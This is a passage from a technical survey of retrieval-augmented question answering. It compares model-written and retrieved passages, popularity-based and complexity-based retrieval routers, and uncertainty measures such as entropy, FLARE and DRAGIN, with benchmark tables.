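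Stale documents are harder to spot, because everything in them may once have been true. One test question was "What does Monsanto own?" The retrieved passage reported that the German company Bayer had completed its purchase of Monsanto on 7 June 2018 and planned to drop the name. InstructGPT wrote that Monsanto "is an American multinational agrochemical and agricultural biotechnology corporation" with headquarters in Missouri, then discussed its seeds and its weedkiller, Roundup. The answers listed as correct include "seed", so the outdated description could not lower the score.

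Suppose a user instead asks which company makes Roundup. The model writes a similar paragraph, undated and in the present tense, that names Monsanto as the producer. The reader finds an exact answer there and replies "Monsanto", which was right until 2018.

The model had some information about the sale, since one of the five generated passages about Monsanto that Yu and colleagues print mentions the takeover, though it opens with the same description of an independent corporation. Decades of text describe Monsanto that way, while only a few years of InstructGPT's training text could have described it as part of Bayer. Generating ten passages instead of one does little to prevent this kind of error, because they all come from the same weights, and a reader may well take their agreement as confirmation.

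Writing a document first therefore improves recall but does not make the recalled fact more current. Suppose the office changes hands every four years on average, and writing first raises the chance of recalling who held it at the cutoff from 0.60 to 0.80. Eighteen months after the cutoff, the chance of a correct answer is then 0.55 with writing first and 0.41 without it. In both cases, 31% of the answers that were right at the cutoff are out of date.

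### Combining written and retrieved passages

Model-written and retrieved passages contain different mistakes, so using both should help, and on average it did. When Yu and colleagues gave the reader both, exact match across the three datasets was 5.7 points higher than with retrieval alone and 4.4 points higher than with GenRead alone. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the smaller reader and also found a large average gain, though on WebQuestions the combination scored 51.1, slightly below the 51.5 for model-written passages alone.

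Combining them goes wrong when the passages disagree. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave models one written and one retrieved passage of about the same length, in random order. They kept only questions for which exactly one of the two passages led the model to the right answer. These are the exact-match scores:

| Model | Natural Questions, written passage right | Natural Questions, retrieved passage right | TriviaQA, written passage right | TriviaQA, retrieved passage right |
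|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 17.7 | 94.6 | 19.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9 | 14.9 | 94.1 | 18.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 90.2 | 18.6 | 92.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8 | 21.5 | 81.2 | 22.2 |

Every model could answer all these questions from the correct passage alone. But when the prompt contained both passages and the retrieved one was correct, GPT-4 got fewer than a fifth of the questions right.

Some preference for model-written passages was reasonable because they were right more often. In GPT-4's 1,883 conflicts on Natural Questions, the written passage was right 1,120 times. Always trusting it would have scored 59.5%, and GPT-4's own choices scored about 61.5%, so GPT-4 could barely tell which passage was correct. For facts that have changed since the training cutoff, the written passage is more likely to be wrong, and the same preference causes serious errors.

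The preference for model-written passages remained when the researchers kept only questions for which the model's answer from memory differed from both passages, so agreement with memory is not enough to explain it. They found two better explanations. Model-written passages share more wording with the question, and the preference was stronger where this difference was larger. They are also complete, while retrieved passages often start or stop in the middle of a thought. When the researchers cut longer model-written passages to length, the preference weakened. On Natural Questions, among answers that matched either passage, the share that matched the model-written one fell from 88% to 74% for GPT-3.5 and from 80% to 61% for Llama 2 13B. Better ways of dividing articles into passages might therefore reduce the bias without changing the model.

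These models are old, and newer ones may weigh sources better. But in Suzgun and colleagues' news tests, Gemini 3 Pro sometimes had the right evidence and overrode it, which suggests that related problems persist. Retrieved text can also cause the opposite error, when a model abandons a correct answer from memory because of an authentic but outdated document.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make the reader favour answers that both sources support. They trained one classifier to judge whether a retrieved passage contains evidence for the right answer, and another to judge whether a written passage agrees with the retrieved one. Their system pairs the passages so that as many as possible agree, puts the best pairs first, and has the reader process each pair together. This beat simple combination by an average of 1.3 points across the three datasets, and by more where conflict was common. On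 the 1.6% of Natural Questions with the most conflict, retrieved passages alone scored 61.8, simple combination 56.6 and pairing 61.0. Pairing therefore recovered most of the points lost by simple combination, but did no better than retrieved passages alone.

*Retrieval-Generation Synergy Augmented Large Language Models* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes another approach, which alternates between the two sources. A model searches Wikipedia with the question and writes a document from the results. It then searches again with the question and that document together, for five rounds. In the "refine" version, the model revises its previous document using the newly found passages. In the "refresh" version, it writes a new document from the latest passages alone, to avoid carrying over mistakes.

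With five example questions in the prompt, LLaMA 33B scored 32.4 on Natural Questions from memory, 29.8 with retrieve-then-read and 31.0 with generate-then-read. Refresh scored 34.0 after one round and 38.0 after later rounds, so much of the gain came from the model writing up the retrieved passages before answering. On TriviaQA, later rounds didn't improve the score. Each test used 500 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little. Refresh makes an outdated draft less likely because each document is based on retrieved text, but the previous draft still influences the next search and could lead it to old pages.

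### Training a model to search its own memory

GenRead changes the prompt but not the writing model's weights. *SSRL* (Self-Search Reinforcement Learning; Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains models to retrieve from their own memory. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model's more successful attempts more probable. The model writes out its reasoning, then a search query, then its own version of the results a search engine would return, and repeats these steps as often as needed before answering. Labels mark each part, but no search takes place.

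In training, the model makes five attempts at each question. A correct answer in the required format earns a reward of 1, a correct answer in the wrong format 0.9, a wrong answer in the right format 0.1, and anything else earns 0. Unlike some other methods, this one does not use the reward to teach the model when to use a real search engine. Fan and colleagues excluded the imagined search results from the text that training directly reinforces, which improved scores.

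After training with imaginary searches, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.1 exact match over six sets of questions, up from 25.0 when it only reasoned before answering. Similar training with ordinary reasoning reached 38.6, so most of the gain did not depend on the imaginary searches. Some of the gain may also come from learning to phrase answers as the tests expect.

Fan and colleagues report that their self-search models outperform models trained to use search. The best search-trained model built on Llama 3.1 8B, ZeroSearch, scored 41.5. It was trained with another language model acting as the search engine and used Google in the test. Self-search leads only because of Bamboogle, a small set of hard questions on which it scored 54.4 and ZeroSearch scored 40.3. Without Bamboogle, ZeroSearch leads by 41.8 to 40.9. Self-search does not clearly beat a model that can use Google, but matching one is impressive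 for a model working from memory.

Because the trained models already write queries in a standard format, Fan and colleagues could replace the imagined results with real ones without further training:

| Model | Before training | Self-search only | One real search | Up to three real searches | All searches real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.7 | 35.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 41.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0 | 43.1 | 41.6 | 35.5 | 40.2 |
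| Qwen2.5 3B | 14.7 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 32.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.4 | 30.2 | 38.0 | 47.9 | 46.8 |

Three of the four models improved, and Qwen2.5 7B with real search scored highest. Llama 3.1 8B, the best at searching its own memory, got worse. Fan and colleagues suggest that real search results differ too much from the ones it had learned to write. They also acknowledge that the models' knowledge stays fixed. The tests could hardly show how much this hurts performance, since all six sets of questions date from 2022 or earlier.

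They then tried a mixture in which the first search is always real and later ones are real only if the model becomes less certain as it writes its query. This cut real searches by 20% to 42%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 41.7, which was higher than with all searches real but lower than from memory alone. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 46.8 to 43.4.

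## PopQA, 2022: retrieving only for little-known subjects

Choosing between memory and retrieval takes the least computation when the choice is based only on the question, before the model has written anything. If the subject is obscure, the model has probably not learned much about it. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) turned this into a rule that decides for each question whether a prompted language model should retrieve. They describe it as the first such rule.

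To test this, the researchers needed questions about subjects ranging from obscure to famous, but existing sets such as Natural Questions mostly cover well-known ones. They built a new set, PopQA, from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relationship and an object. Using a template for each of 16 relationships, they turned the facts into about 14,000 questions, such as "Who was the director of Black?" They measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page, as a proxy for how often the web discusses it. Counting mentions in the training text would be more direct, but it takes a lot of computation, and OpenAI has not published GPT-3's training text.

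Mallen and colleagues tested ten models, from 1.3 billion parameters up to GPT-3, and counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer. Answering from memory, GPT-3 got 35% of the questions right and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX got 25%. Nearly all the benefit of size came from questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 15%, GPT-NeoX 16% and GPT-3 19%. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses, since a place's name often suggests which country it is in.

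They then gave the models the top paragraph that a search of Wikipedia returned. For GPT-3 with Contriever, a search system that compares numerical summaries of texts, the 14,000 questions divided like this:

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval raised accuracy by seven points, but it also made wrong about 29% of the answers that GPT-3 had right without it. Bad search results were the main cause. The retrieved paragraph contained an accepted answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval corrected a wrong answer, but in only 14% of those where it replaced a right one. For the question about *Black*, an Indian film by Sanjay Leela Bhansali, the search found an American director called Noel Black, and GPT-3 gave his name.

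These figures cover subjects of all kinds, and Mallen and colleagues do not give a separate rate for popular ones. They report that GPT-3 was at least as accurate from memory as with retrieval on popular subjects, so retrieval must have made at least as many correct answers wrong on those subjects as it corrected.

### A threshold on page views

The rule works as follows:

1. Take a set of development questions with known answers, and have the model answer each one twice, from memory and with retrieval.
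2. For each relationship, try every possible popularity threshold. Score each threshold by using the retrieval answers for subjects below it and the memory answers for the rest, and keep the threshold with the highest accuracy.
3. For a new question, look up the subject's page views. Retrieve if they are below the threshold for that relationship, and otherwise answer from memory.

The threshold is an estimate of the popularity at which p(memory) reaches p(search), ignoring the resources a search uses. Mallen and colleagues chose thresholds on three quarters of PopQA, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The test was favourable because the development and test questions came from the same templates, and because the system was always given each question's subject and relationship, which a deployed system would have to work out.

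The best version, which combined Contriever with GenRead, scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than any method that treated all questions alike. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less, because they did best when they retrieved almost every time. GPT-NeoX could skip retrieval on more than 20% of questions, and GPT-3 could skip it on 60% when paired with BM25, an older search method that matches words.

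Retrieving with BM25 only for little-known subjects cut the cost of using GPT-3 by about half compared with always retrieving. Mallen and colleagues report that 1,000 questions cost $0.46 from memory and $2.80 with BM25, so retrieving for 40% of them would cost about $1.40. The most accurate version, which combined GenRead and Contriever, did not save money. GenRead cost $3.25 per 1,000 questions and Contriever $3.08, so any mixture of the two costs more than always retrieving with Contriever.

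Whether small models should retrieve every time is disputed. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) found that Qwen2.5 7B failed 51% of the questions it could answer from memory when it was given ordinary retrieved passages, and 42% when it was given a passage known to contain the answer. But Pandey's collection held only about 2% of English Wikipedia, and he scored by exact match, which penalises right answers given in full sentences. Retrieval probably does distract small models, though less often than he measured.

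Popularity still matters for newer models. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages in their study. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without reasoning first, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored and 63.3% of the rare ones. With reasoning, those figures rose to about 96% and 83%. A threshold tuned for GPT-3 would therefore make a newer model search far too often, and developers would have to retune it for each model and reasoning setting. But popularity made little difference for Llama 4 Scout in *Beyond Questions* (2026), which measured popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about a subject. The model recalled only 6% to 8% of the facts at every level of popularity.

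Page views are also a rough measure, because a question about a famous person can have an obscure answer, such as their mother's name. According to *LMEnt* (2025), accuracy on PopQA is more closely related to the number of training passages that mention both the subject and the answer than to page views. But a router can't use that number before the model has answered, because counting those passages requires the answer.

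### Popular subjects whose facts change

PopQA could hardly have exposed a problem with stale answers, because its questions cover relationships such as birthplaces, parents, film directors and capital cities, nearly all of which stay the same. The retrieval collection was also a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, about four years old when the paper appeared.

Page views help predict whether a model learned a fact, but not whether the fact is still true. If a user asks who the prime minister of Japan is, a rule tuned on facts that don't change would have the model answer from memory, because Japan's page gets so many views. With the invented figures used earlier for an officeholder, that choice lowers accuracy by 23 points eighteen months after the cutoff.

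News could make the error worse. When a government falls, people look up the country and its leaders, and the extra page views push the subject further above the threshold just as the answer changes. A sudden rise in views should count in favour of searching.

A model may name a former officeholder even when the successor is in its training data. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, collected 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024 in five kinds of post, including heads of state, heads of government and chief executives. When asked a plain question, the four open models they tested gave the old name a higher probability than the new one in 53% to 54% of cases. That is close to chance, and the cases include many people about whom the models had learned little.

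Hossain and colleagues therefore kept only the handovers for which a model gave the new name a reasonable probability once the question included a suitable date. In 4% to 10% of these cases, the models still gave the old name by default, even though the dated question brought out the new one. The rate was highest for heads of state in every model, at 7% to 24%, and these are the kind of popular subject that the threshold rule leaves to memory. Putting a short date at the start of the prompt recovered the new name in 61% to 81% of the conflicts, and it takes much less computation than a search. It can't help with a handover after the cutoff, and it would be hard for a router to detect when a date is needed. A detector that read the models' internal activity had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.66, which is the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.

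The rule's separate threshold for each relationship offers a partial remedy. If a developer added "head of government" as a relationship and took the development answers from after the training cutoff, memory would fail often enough on popular countries to raise that threshold. The developer would have to keep updating those answers and resetting the threshold, because the model's memory becomes more outdated every month. Another approach is to predict how long a fact will stay true. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) describes a system that did this and performed better than either always using memory or always retrieving, while retrieving for under half the questions.

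### Routers that judge complexity or other features

In *Adaptive-RAG*, Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2024) based the decision to retrieve on the question's complexity instead of its subject's popularity. Their router, a small language model, predicts whether a question needs no retrieval, one search, or several searches with reasoning in between. To label the training questions, they ran all three methods on each one and chose the simplest that gave the right answer. If all three failed, they assigned one search to questions from single-fact datasets and several to questions from datasets that require combining facts.

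They tested it on 500 questions from each of six datasets, three of each kind. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that contain the reference answer, and time is relative to a single search with the same model:

| Method | FLAN-T5-XL (3 billion), accuracy | Time | GPT-3.5, accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 16.0 | 0.11 | 44.3 | 0.71 |
| Popularity rule | 26.7 | 0.56 | 45.3 | 0.86 |
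| Always one search | 38.9 | 1.00 | 45.3 | 1.00 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 42.1 | 3.60 | 49.0 | 1.46 |
| Always several searches | 43.7 | 8.81 | 49.7 | 3.33 |
| Adaptive-RAG with a perfect classifier | 49.9 | 2.11 | 58.6 | 1.03 |

The comparison is unfair to the popularity rule. In each dataset with separate FLAN-T5-XL results, the rule retrieved for exactly half the questions, so its threshold seems to have been set at the dataset's median instead of tuned for accuracy. A tuned rule would have retrieved almost always for a model this small and scored about 39. Even so, the result is evidence against popularity as a signal. Retrieving for a random half of the questions would have scored about 27.4 with FLAN-T5-XL and 44.8 with GPT-3.5, so page views did slightly worse than chance for one model and slightly better for the other.

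Adaptive-RAG's advantage came from searching more. With FLAN-T5-XL, it gained between 4 and 11 points over a single search on the three harder datasets, but did no better than a single search on any of the three single-fact datasets. On Natural Questions, it searched exactly once for every question. It is useful for deciding how much to search, since it gets close to the accuracy of always searching repeatedly in less than half the time. Its classifier chose the right class 54.5% of the time overall, but it was poor at deciding whether to search at all. It recognised only 31% of the questions that needed no retrieval, and sent 47% of them to one search and 22% to several.

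Complexity is also a poor guide to whether a model should look up who the prime minister of Japan is, since few questions are simpler. The classifier's training labels depend on whether a particular model's answers match a particular set of reference answers, so if the model's knowledge and the reference answers were both old, the label would be "no retrieval". *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) makes a related objection, that a classifier trained this way may not suit a different model.

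Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) tried a much wider range of signals in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*. They computed 27 features in seven groups, including page views, the number of Wikidata facts about each subject, how often its name occurs in a large text collection, and the question's type and complexity. A conventional classifier then predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B needed to retrieve. Most of the features don't require calling the language model, although one group uses confidence scores that the model gave in advance. Another group rates the relevance of the retrieved text, so using it can't avoid a retrieval.

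These are some of the results, with the share of questions for which the system retrieved in brackets:

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 44.6 | 63.6 | 28.6 | 31.8 |
| Always retrieve | 49.6 | 61.0 | 41.0 | 37.4 |
| Popularity features | 49.8 (92%) | 63.2 (15%) | 41.0 (94%) | 35.6 (84%) |
| Question type | 49.6 (88%) | 64.0 (29%) | 39.6 (88%) | 35.6 (74%) |
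| Perfect choice | 60.8 (55%) | 73.6 (36%) | 46.0 (71%) | 50.0 (68%) |

Marina and colleagues conclude that their features match methods that need more computation, including those based on the model's own uncertainty. That is roughly true, but mostly because none of the methods that choose between memory and a single search did much better than the better fixed policy, whether that was always retrieving or never retrieving. Each dataset had 500 questions, and the popularity features beat always retrieving on Natural Questions by only one question. The classifier seems mainly to have learned that retrieval usually helps on one dataset and usually hurts on another. That is useful to a company whose users all ask similar questions, but it doesn't show which individual questions need a search.

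A subject's popularity is probably a much better guide to when to retrieve on PopQA than on ordinary question sets. Mallen and colleagues deliberately included subjects across the whole range of fame, and each question asks about one relationship of one subject. Ordinary question sets cover a narrower range of popularity, and their questions differ more in other ways.

A question also contains little information about p(search), which depends on the documents available. *RAGRouter-Bench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the documents matter when choosing between retrieval methods. With the model DeepSeek-V3, a method that follows links between named things answered 90% of simple factual questions about a Wikipedia collection, compared with 11% for ordinary passage search. On a collection of literature, ordinary search did better, by 84% to 71%. A router given only the question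 type can't choose the right method for both collections. In the Danish-language production system described in *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), the best classifier that used only the question scored 4.269, compared with 4.258 for using one retrieval method every time.

### Whether larger models need retrieval less

Mallen and colleagues found that larger models could skip more retrievals, which suggests that retrieval might become unnecessary as models grow. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), Singh, Yu and colleagues studied the trade-off between memorizing and retrieving by training models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They built retrieval stores of up to 20 billion tokens from the same collection, some with text the model had not seen in training and others with text it had. The models answered questions from nine test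 sets, with and without five retrieved passages.

The main measure is loss, L, which is lower when the model gives the right answer a higher probability. With N for the number of parameters, D for training tokens and R for tokens in the store, all in billions, the fitted relation is

L = P(N, D) − C × N^(−δ) × (D / 10N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR)

P(N, D) is the loss without retrieval, which falls as the model or its training data grows. The rest is the benefit of retrieval, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each test set. Larger models benefit less if δ is positive, and models with more training data per parameter benefit less if ζ is positive. Both constants were positive on seven of the nine test sets. On Natural Questions δ was 0.60, so a model ten times larger, with the same amount of training data per parameter, would get about a quarter of the reduction in loss. The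 formula's average error on configurations left out of the fit was 6.3%, compared with 7.0% for a simpler formula in which every model benefited equally from retrieval.

In the median case, a store with only one token of text per model parameter gave 91% of the largest gain. In the three largest models, retrieving from the training text gave 72% to 92% of the gain from retrieving unseen text, so most of the benefit came from showing the model text it had been trained on.

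Retrieval replaced more training when the model had already been trained more. On Natural Questions, one token stored for retrieval was worth about 0.2 extra training tokens for a model trained on one token per parameter, 2.7 at ten tokens per parameter and 13.6 at a hundred. These figures rise mainly because further training helps less and less, so retrieval can replace many training tokens and still improve results only slightly.

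Whether larger models need retrieval less depends on the measure. When Singh and colleagues fitted the same relation to accuracy on the six multiple-choice tests, the signs reversed, and larger and more heavily trained models gained more from retrieval on all six. Retrieval raised the probability of the right answer most in small models, but it did more in large models to rank the right answer above the other options. Those six tests cover science and common sense. On Natural Questions and SimpleQA, the two sets closest to PopQA, exact-match scores barely varied, so there is no reliable accuracy result for recalling facts.

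The study by Singh and colleagues gives little reason to expect that large models can do without retrieval, and its largest model is far smaller than those behind today's leading chatbots. PopQA is better evidence that larger models need retrieval less, but only for popular facts that don't change. Extra parameters cannot supply facts newer than a model's training text. The researchers did not test such facts, because they drew the training text and the retrieval stores from one collection.

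## Retrieving when the model is unsure: a comparison of methods, 2025

Letting a model start to answer and measuring its uncertainty gives a router information about that particular model that the question alone does not. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) compared this to an open-book quiz, in which people open the book only when they are uncertain. It studied a system that looked up similar text before predicting every token, which made it about fourteen times slower. The lookups improved predictions overall but lowered the probability of the correct token 61% of the time, so a perfect router could have skipped most of them and predicted better. A small network that used the model's confidence, among other features, skipped half the lookups with almost no loss.

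### Turning uncertainty into a number

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The simplest measure of uncertainty is the probability of the token it picks. Another is entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread:

H = −Σ p(v) × ln p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability.

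Suppose a model has to say when a bridge opened, and each year is a single token. It gives 1932 a probability of 0.7, 1931 a probability of 0.2 and 1930 a probability of 0.1. The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it would be about 0.11.

Most answers have several tokens, so a system has to combine their entropies, usually by taking the mean or the maximum. If an answer's three tokens have entropies of 0.80, 0.11 and 0.11, the mean is 0.34 and the maximum is 0.80. A system that retrieves above a threshold of 0.5 would retrieve using the maximum but not the mean. Developers therefore set a separate threshold for each measure by trying different values on questions with known answers.

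*Decide Then Retrieve* averages the negative logarithms of the chosen tokens' probabilities instead. If those probabilities were 0.7, 0.98 and 0.98, the uncertainty would be about 0.13. In tests with Qwen2.5 models, raising the uncertainty threshold let more questions skip retrieval, and the accuracy of the answers from memory fell steadily. This is the expected result if the model is less likely to know the answer when its uncertainty is higher.

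Many commercial models do not provide the token probabilities that some uncertainty measures require. These measures also mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. For example, a model may split probability between "It opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1932" while assigning a high probability to the year.

The alternative is to have the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and see whether the answers agree. For K answers, the average similarity is

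S = 2 / (K(K − 1)) × Σ sim(a, b)

where the sum runs over every pair of answers a and b. Suppose five attempts give 1932, 1932, 1932, 1931 and 1930, and sim is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Three of the ten pairs match, so S is 0.3. If four of the five answers had been 1932, six pairs would match and S would be 0.6. A system that retrieves when S is below 0.5 would search in the first case but not in the second.

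Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, using each group's share of the answers as its probability. It is 0.95 in the first case and 0.50 in the second. Grouping by meaning mostly prevents differences in wording from being counted as uncertainty, but the model has to generate the extra answers.

AUROC measures how well any of these uncertainty scores separates wrong answers from right ones. If three wrong answers have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and two right ones have 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a system can have a good AUROC and still search far too often because its threshold is too low.

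### Checking an answer while the model writes it

A long answer may need facts that the question does not mention. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced FLARE, which checks the model's confidence one sentence at a time:

1. The model drafts the next sentence without reading any documents.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, the system keeps the sentence.
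3. Otherwise, the system uses the draft as a search query, and the model rewrites the sentence after reading the results.

A draft used as a search query may contain the mistake the search is supposed to correct. If a model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, a search for that sentence may find pages about the wrong university. FLARE therefore deletes the improbable tokens from the query, or has another model turn each doubtful phrase into a question, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

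GPT-3.5's exact-match score on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining facts, was 28.2 from memory, 39.4 with one search and 51.0 with FLARE. Most of FLARE's advantage came from its queries. When Jiang and colleagues searched before every sentence regardless of confidence, the score was 39.0 using the previous sentence as the query and 48.8 using a draft of the next one. Deleting the doubtful tokens from the draft accounted for the rest.

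FLARE's confidence threshold mainly reduced the number of searches. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, accuracy stopped rising once about 60% of sentences triggered a search. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need common sense, accuracy fell once more than half of sentences triggered a search. Accuracy on StrategyQA was 72.9% with no search, 68.6% with a single search at the start, and 77.3% with FLARE. FLARE gave no significant gain on two other datasets, one of short conversational replies and one of long answers to open-ended questions.

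One improbable token is enough to trigger FLARE, even if the token hardly matters. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, tried to fix this by giving each token a score:

score = H × a × s

DRAGIN scores each token by multiplying three factors, H, a and s. H is the token's entropy, and a is the most attention any later token gives it. Attention is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly one token influences the processing of another. The factor s is 0 for common words such as "the" and 1 for everything else. If the year 1932 has an entropy of 0.80 and a maximum attention of 0.5, it scores 0.40. A "the" with an entropy of 1.5 scores 0. With a threshold of 0.3, only the year would trigger a search. DRAGIN then cuts the text off at that token, builds a query from the earlier words that received the most attention, and has the model continue with three retrieved documents in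 its prompt.

*SeaKR* (2024) estimates uncertainty from the model's internal activity before each step of reasoning. It also uses the estimate to rank the retrieved passages.

Shen, Qu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Think-then-Act* that drafting first wastes a step on questions that plainly need a search. Before the model answers, their system asks it for the probability that it will answer correctly, and retrieves if this is below 0.5. With GPT-3.5, the system scored 56.9 on HotpotQA, another set of questions that combine facts, compared with 52.3 for always retrieving. But they did not compare it with FLARE, and some of the gain may come from a separate step that rewrites unclear questions. The stated probabilities also look crude. The model gave itself a 0.5 chance of correctly answering "What is popular science?" and then answered sensibly.

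The strength of the objection depends on how often the draft turns out to be good enough. If a draft costs d, searching and reading the results costs s, and the system searches for a share r of questions, then drafting first saves money when

d + r × s < s, or r < 1 − d/s

If a draft uses a tenth of the resources of a search, drafting first saves resources when it avoids more than a tenth of the searches. That is easy on quiz questions but proved very hard on questions that combine facts.

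### Thirty-five methods on the same questions

Researchers who introduce a method tend to test it with a model of their choice and against few simple alternatives. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge* (Moskvoretskii, Marina and colleagues, 2025) compares 35 methods, all using Llama 3.1 8B and BM25 search over the same copy of Wikipedia.

Eight of the methods were published pipelines: FLARE, DRAGIN, SeaKR, the Adaptive-RAG classifier, IRCoT and three versions of Rowen. IRCoT searches after each sentence of reasoning until the model reaches an answer. Rowen checks whether answers agree between English and Chinese, between two models, or both. The other 27 methods were uncertainty estimates. Some use token probabilities or entropy, some compare sampled answers, three measure how unusual the model's internal activity is, and a hybrid uses all of these.

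For each uncertainty estimate, the model first answered from memory. A simple classifier, trained on other questions, then used the estimate to predict whether that answer was wrong. If the classifier predicted an error, the system retrieved once and answered again.

The tests used 500 questions from each of six datasets. Questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD can be answered with a single fact, while those in 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue require combining facts. People wrote the SQuAD questions about particular Wikipedia passages. Accuracy is again the percentage of answers that contain the reference answer. The last two columns of each table give averages per question across that table's three datasets, and "best estimate" is whichever of the 27 estimates did best on each dataset.

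| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 44.6 | 17.6 | 63.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always retrieve once | 49.6 | 31.2 | 61.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| IRCoT | 47.8 | 26.8 | 60.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 49.6 | 28.6 | 62.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| FLARE | 45.0 | 23.8 | 64.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0 | 29.8 | 66.6 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| SeaKR | 40.6 | 26.8 | 65.6 | 14.6 | 1.0 |
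| Rowen, both checks | 49.4 | 19.6 | 65.6 | 54.2 | 7.1 |
| Mean entropy | 49.8 | 31.4 | 65.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Similarity of sampled answers | 51.2 | 31.8 | 64.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Best estimate | 51.2 | 31.8 | 66.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Perfect choice | 60.8 | 36.0 | 73.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

| Method | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 31.8 | 28.6 | 10.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
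| Always retrieve once | 37.4 | 41.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| IRCoT | 45.4 | 43.8 | 13.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 45.4 | 41.4 | 14.0 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| FLARE | 42.4 | 37.2 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| DRAGIN | 45.6 | 43.0 | 13.4 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| SeaKR | 39.8 | 42.4 | 11.8 | 11.5 | 2.2 |
| Rowen, both checks | 44.4 | 35.4 | 10.2 | 67.3 | 8.3 |
| Mean entropy | 37.8 | 41.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Similarity of sampled answers | 37.6 | 41.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
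| Best estimate | 38.4 | 41.4 | 10.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Perfect choice | 50.0 | 46.0 | 16.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The simple estimates did very well on single-fact questions. The best of them beat every pipeline on Natural Questions and SQuAD. On TriviaQA, it answered two fewer questions correctly than DRAGIN, which made more than twice as many model calls.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the results on the harder datasets as comparable. That is fair for HotpotQA, where the best pipeline led by 2.4 points, but it understates the gap on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where DRAGIN led by 7.2. The estimates triggered a search for nearly every question in these datasets, so their scores are close to those of always retrieving once, and the draft was almost always wasted, as Shen and colleagues would predict. The successful pipelines did better because they could search several times.

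On the three harder datasets, DRAGIN's AUROC for detecting wrong answers from memory was between 0.46 and 0.51, no better than guessing. Mean entropy reached 0.64 to 0.70 on the same questions. DRAGIN's gains must therefore come from its extra searches, its queries or its step-by-step reasoning rather than from better decisions about when to search, much as FLARE's gains came mostly from its queries.

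SeaKR had the highest AUROC of any method on the single-fact datasets, up to 0.78 on TriviaQA. But with the threshold from the original paper, it retrieved for every question in those datasets, so its uncertainty estimates had no effect on whether it searched. On the harder datasets, its AUROC fell to between 0.37 and 0.56. Another estimate came from asking the model whether its own answer was true. It had the third-worst average rank for AUROC among the 27. This result is a reason to measure a model's uncertainty rather than ask the model about it, although an 8-billion-parameter model may be unusually bad at judging itself.

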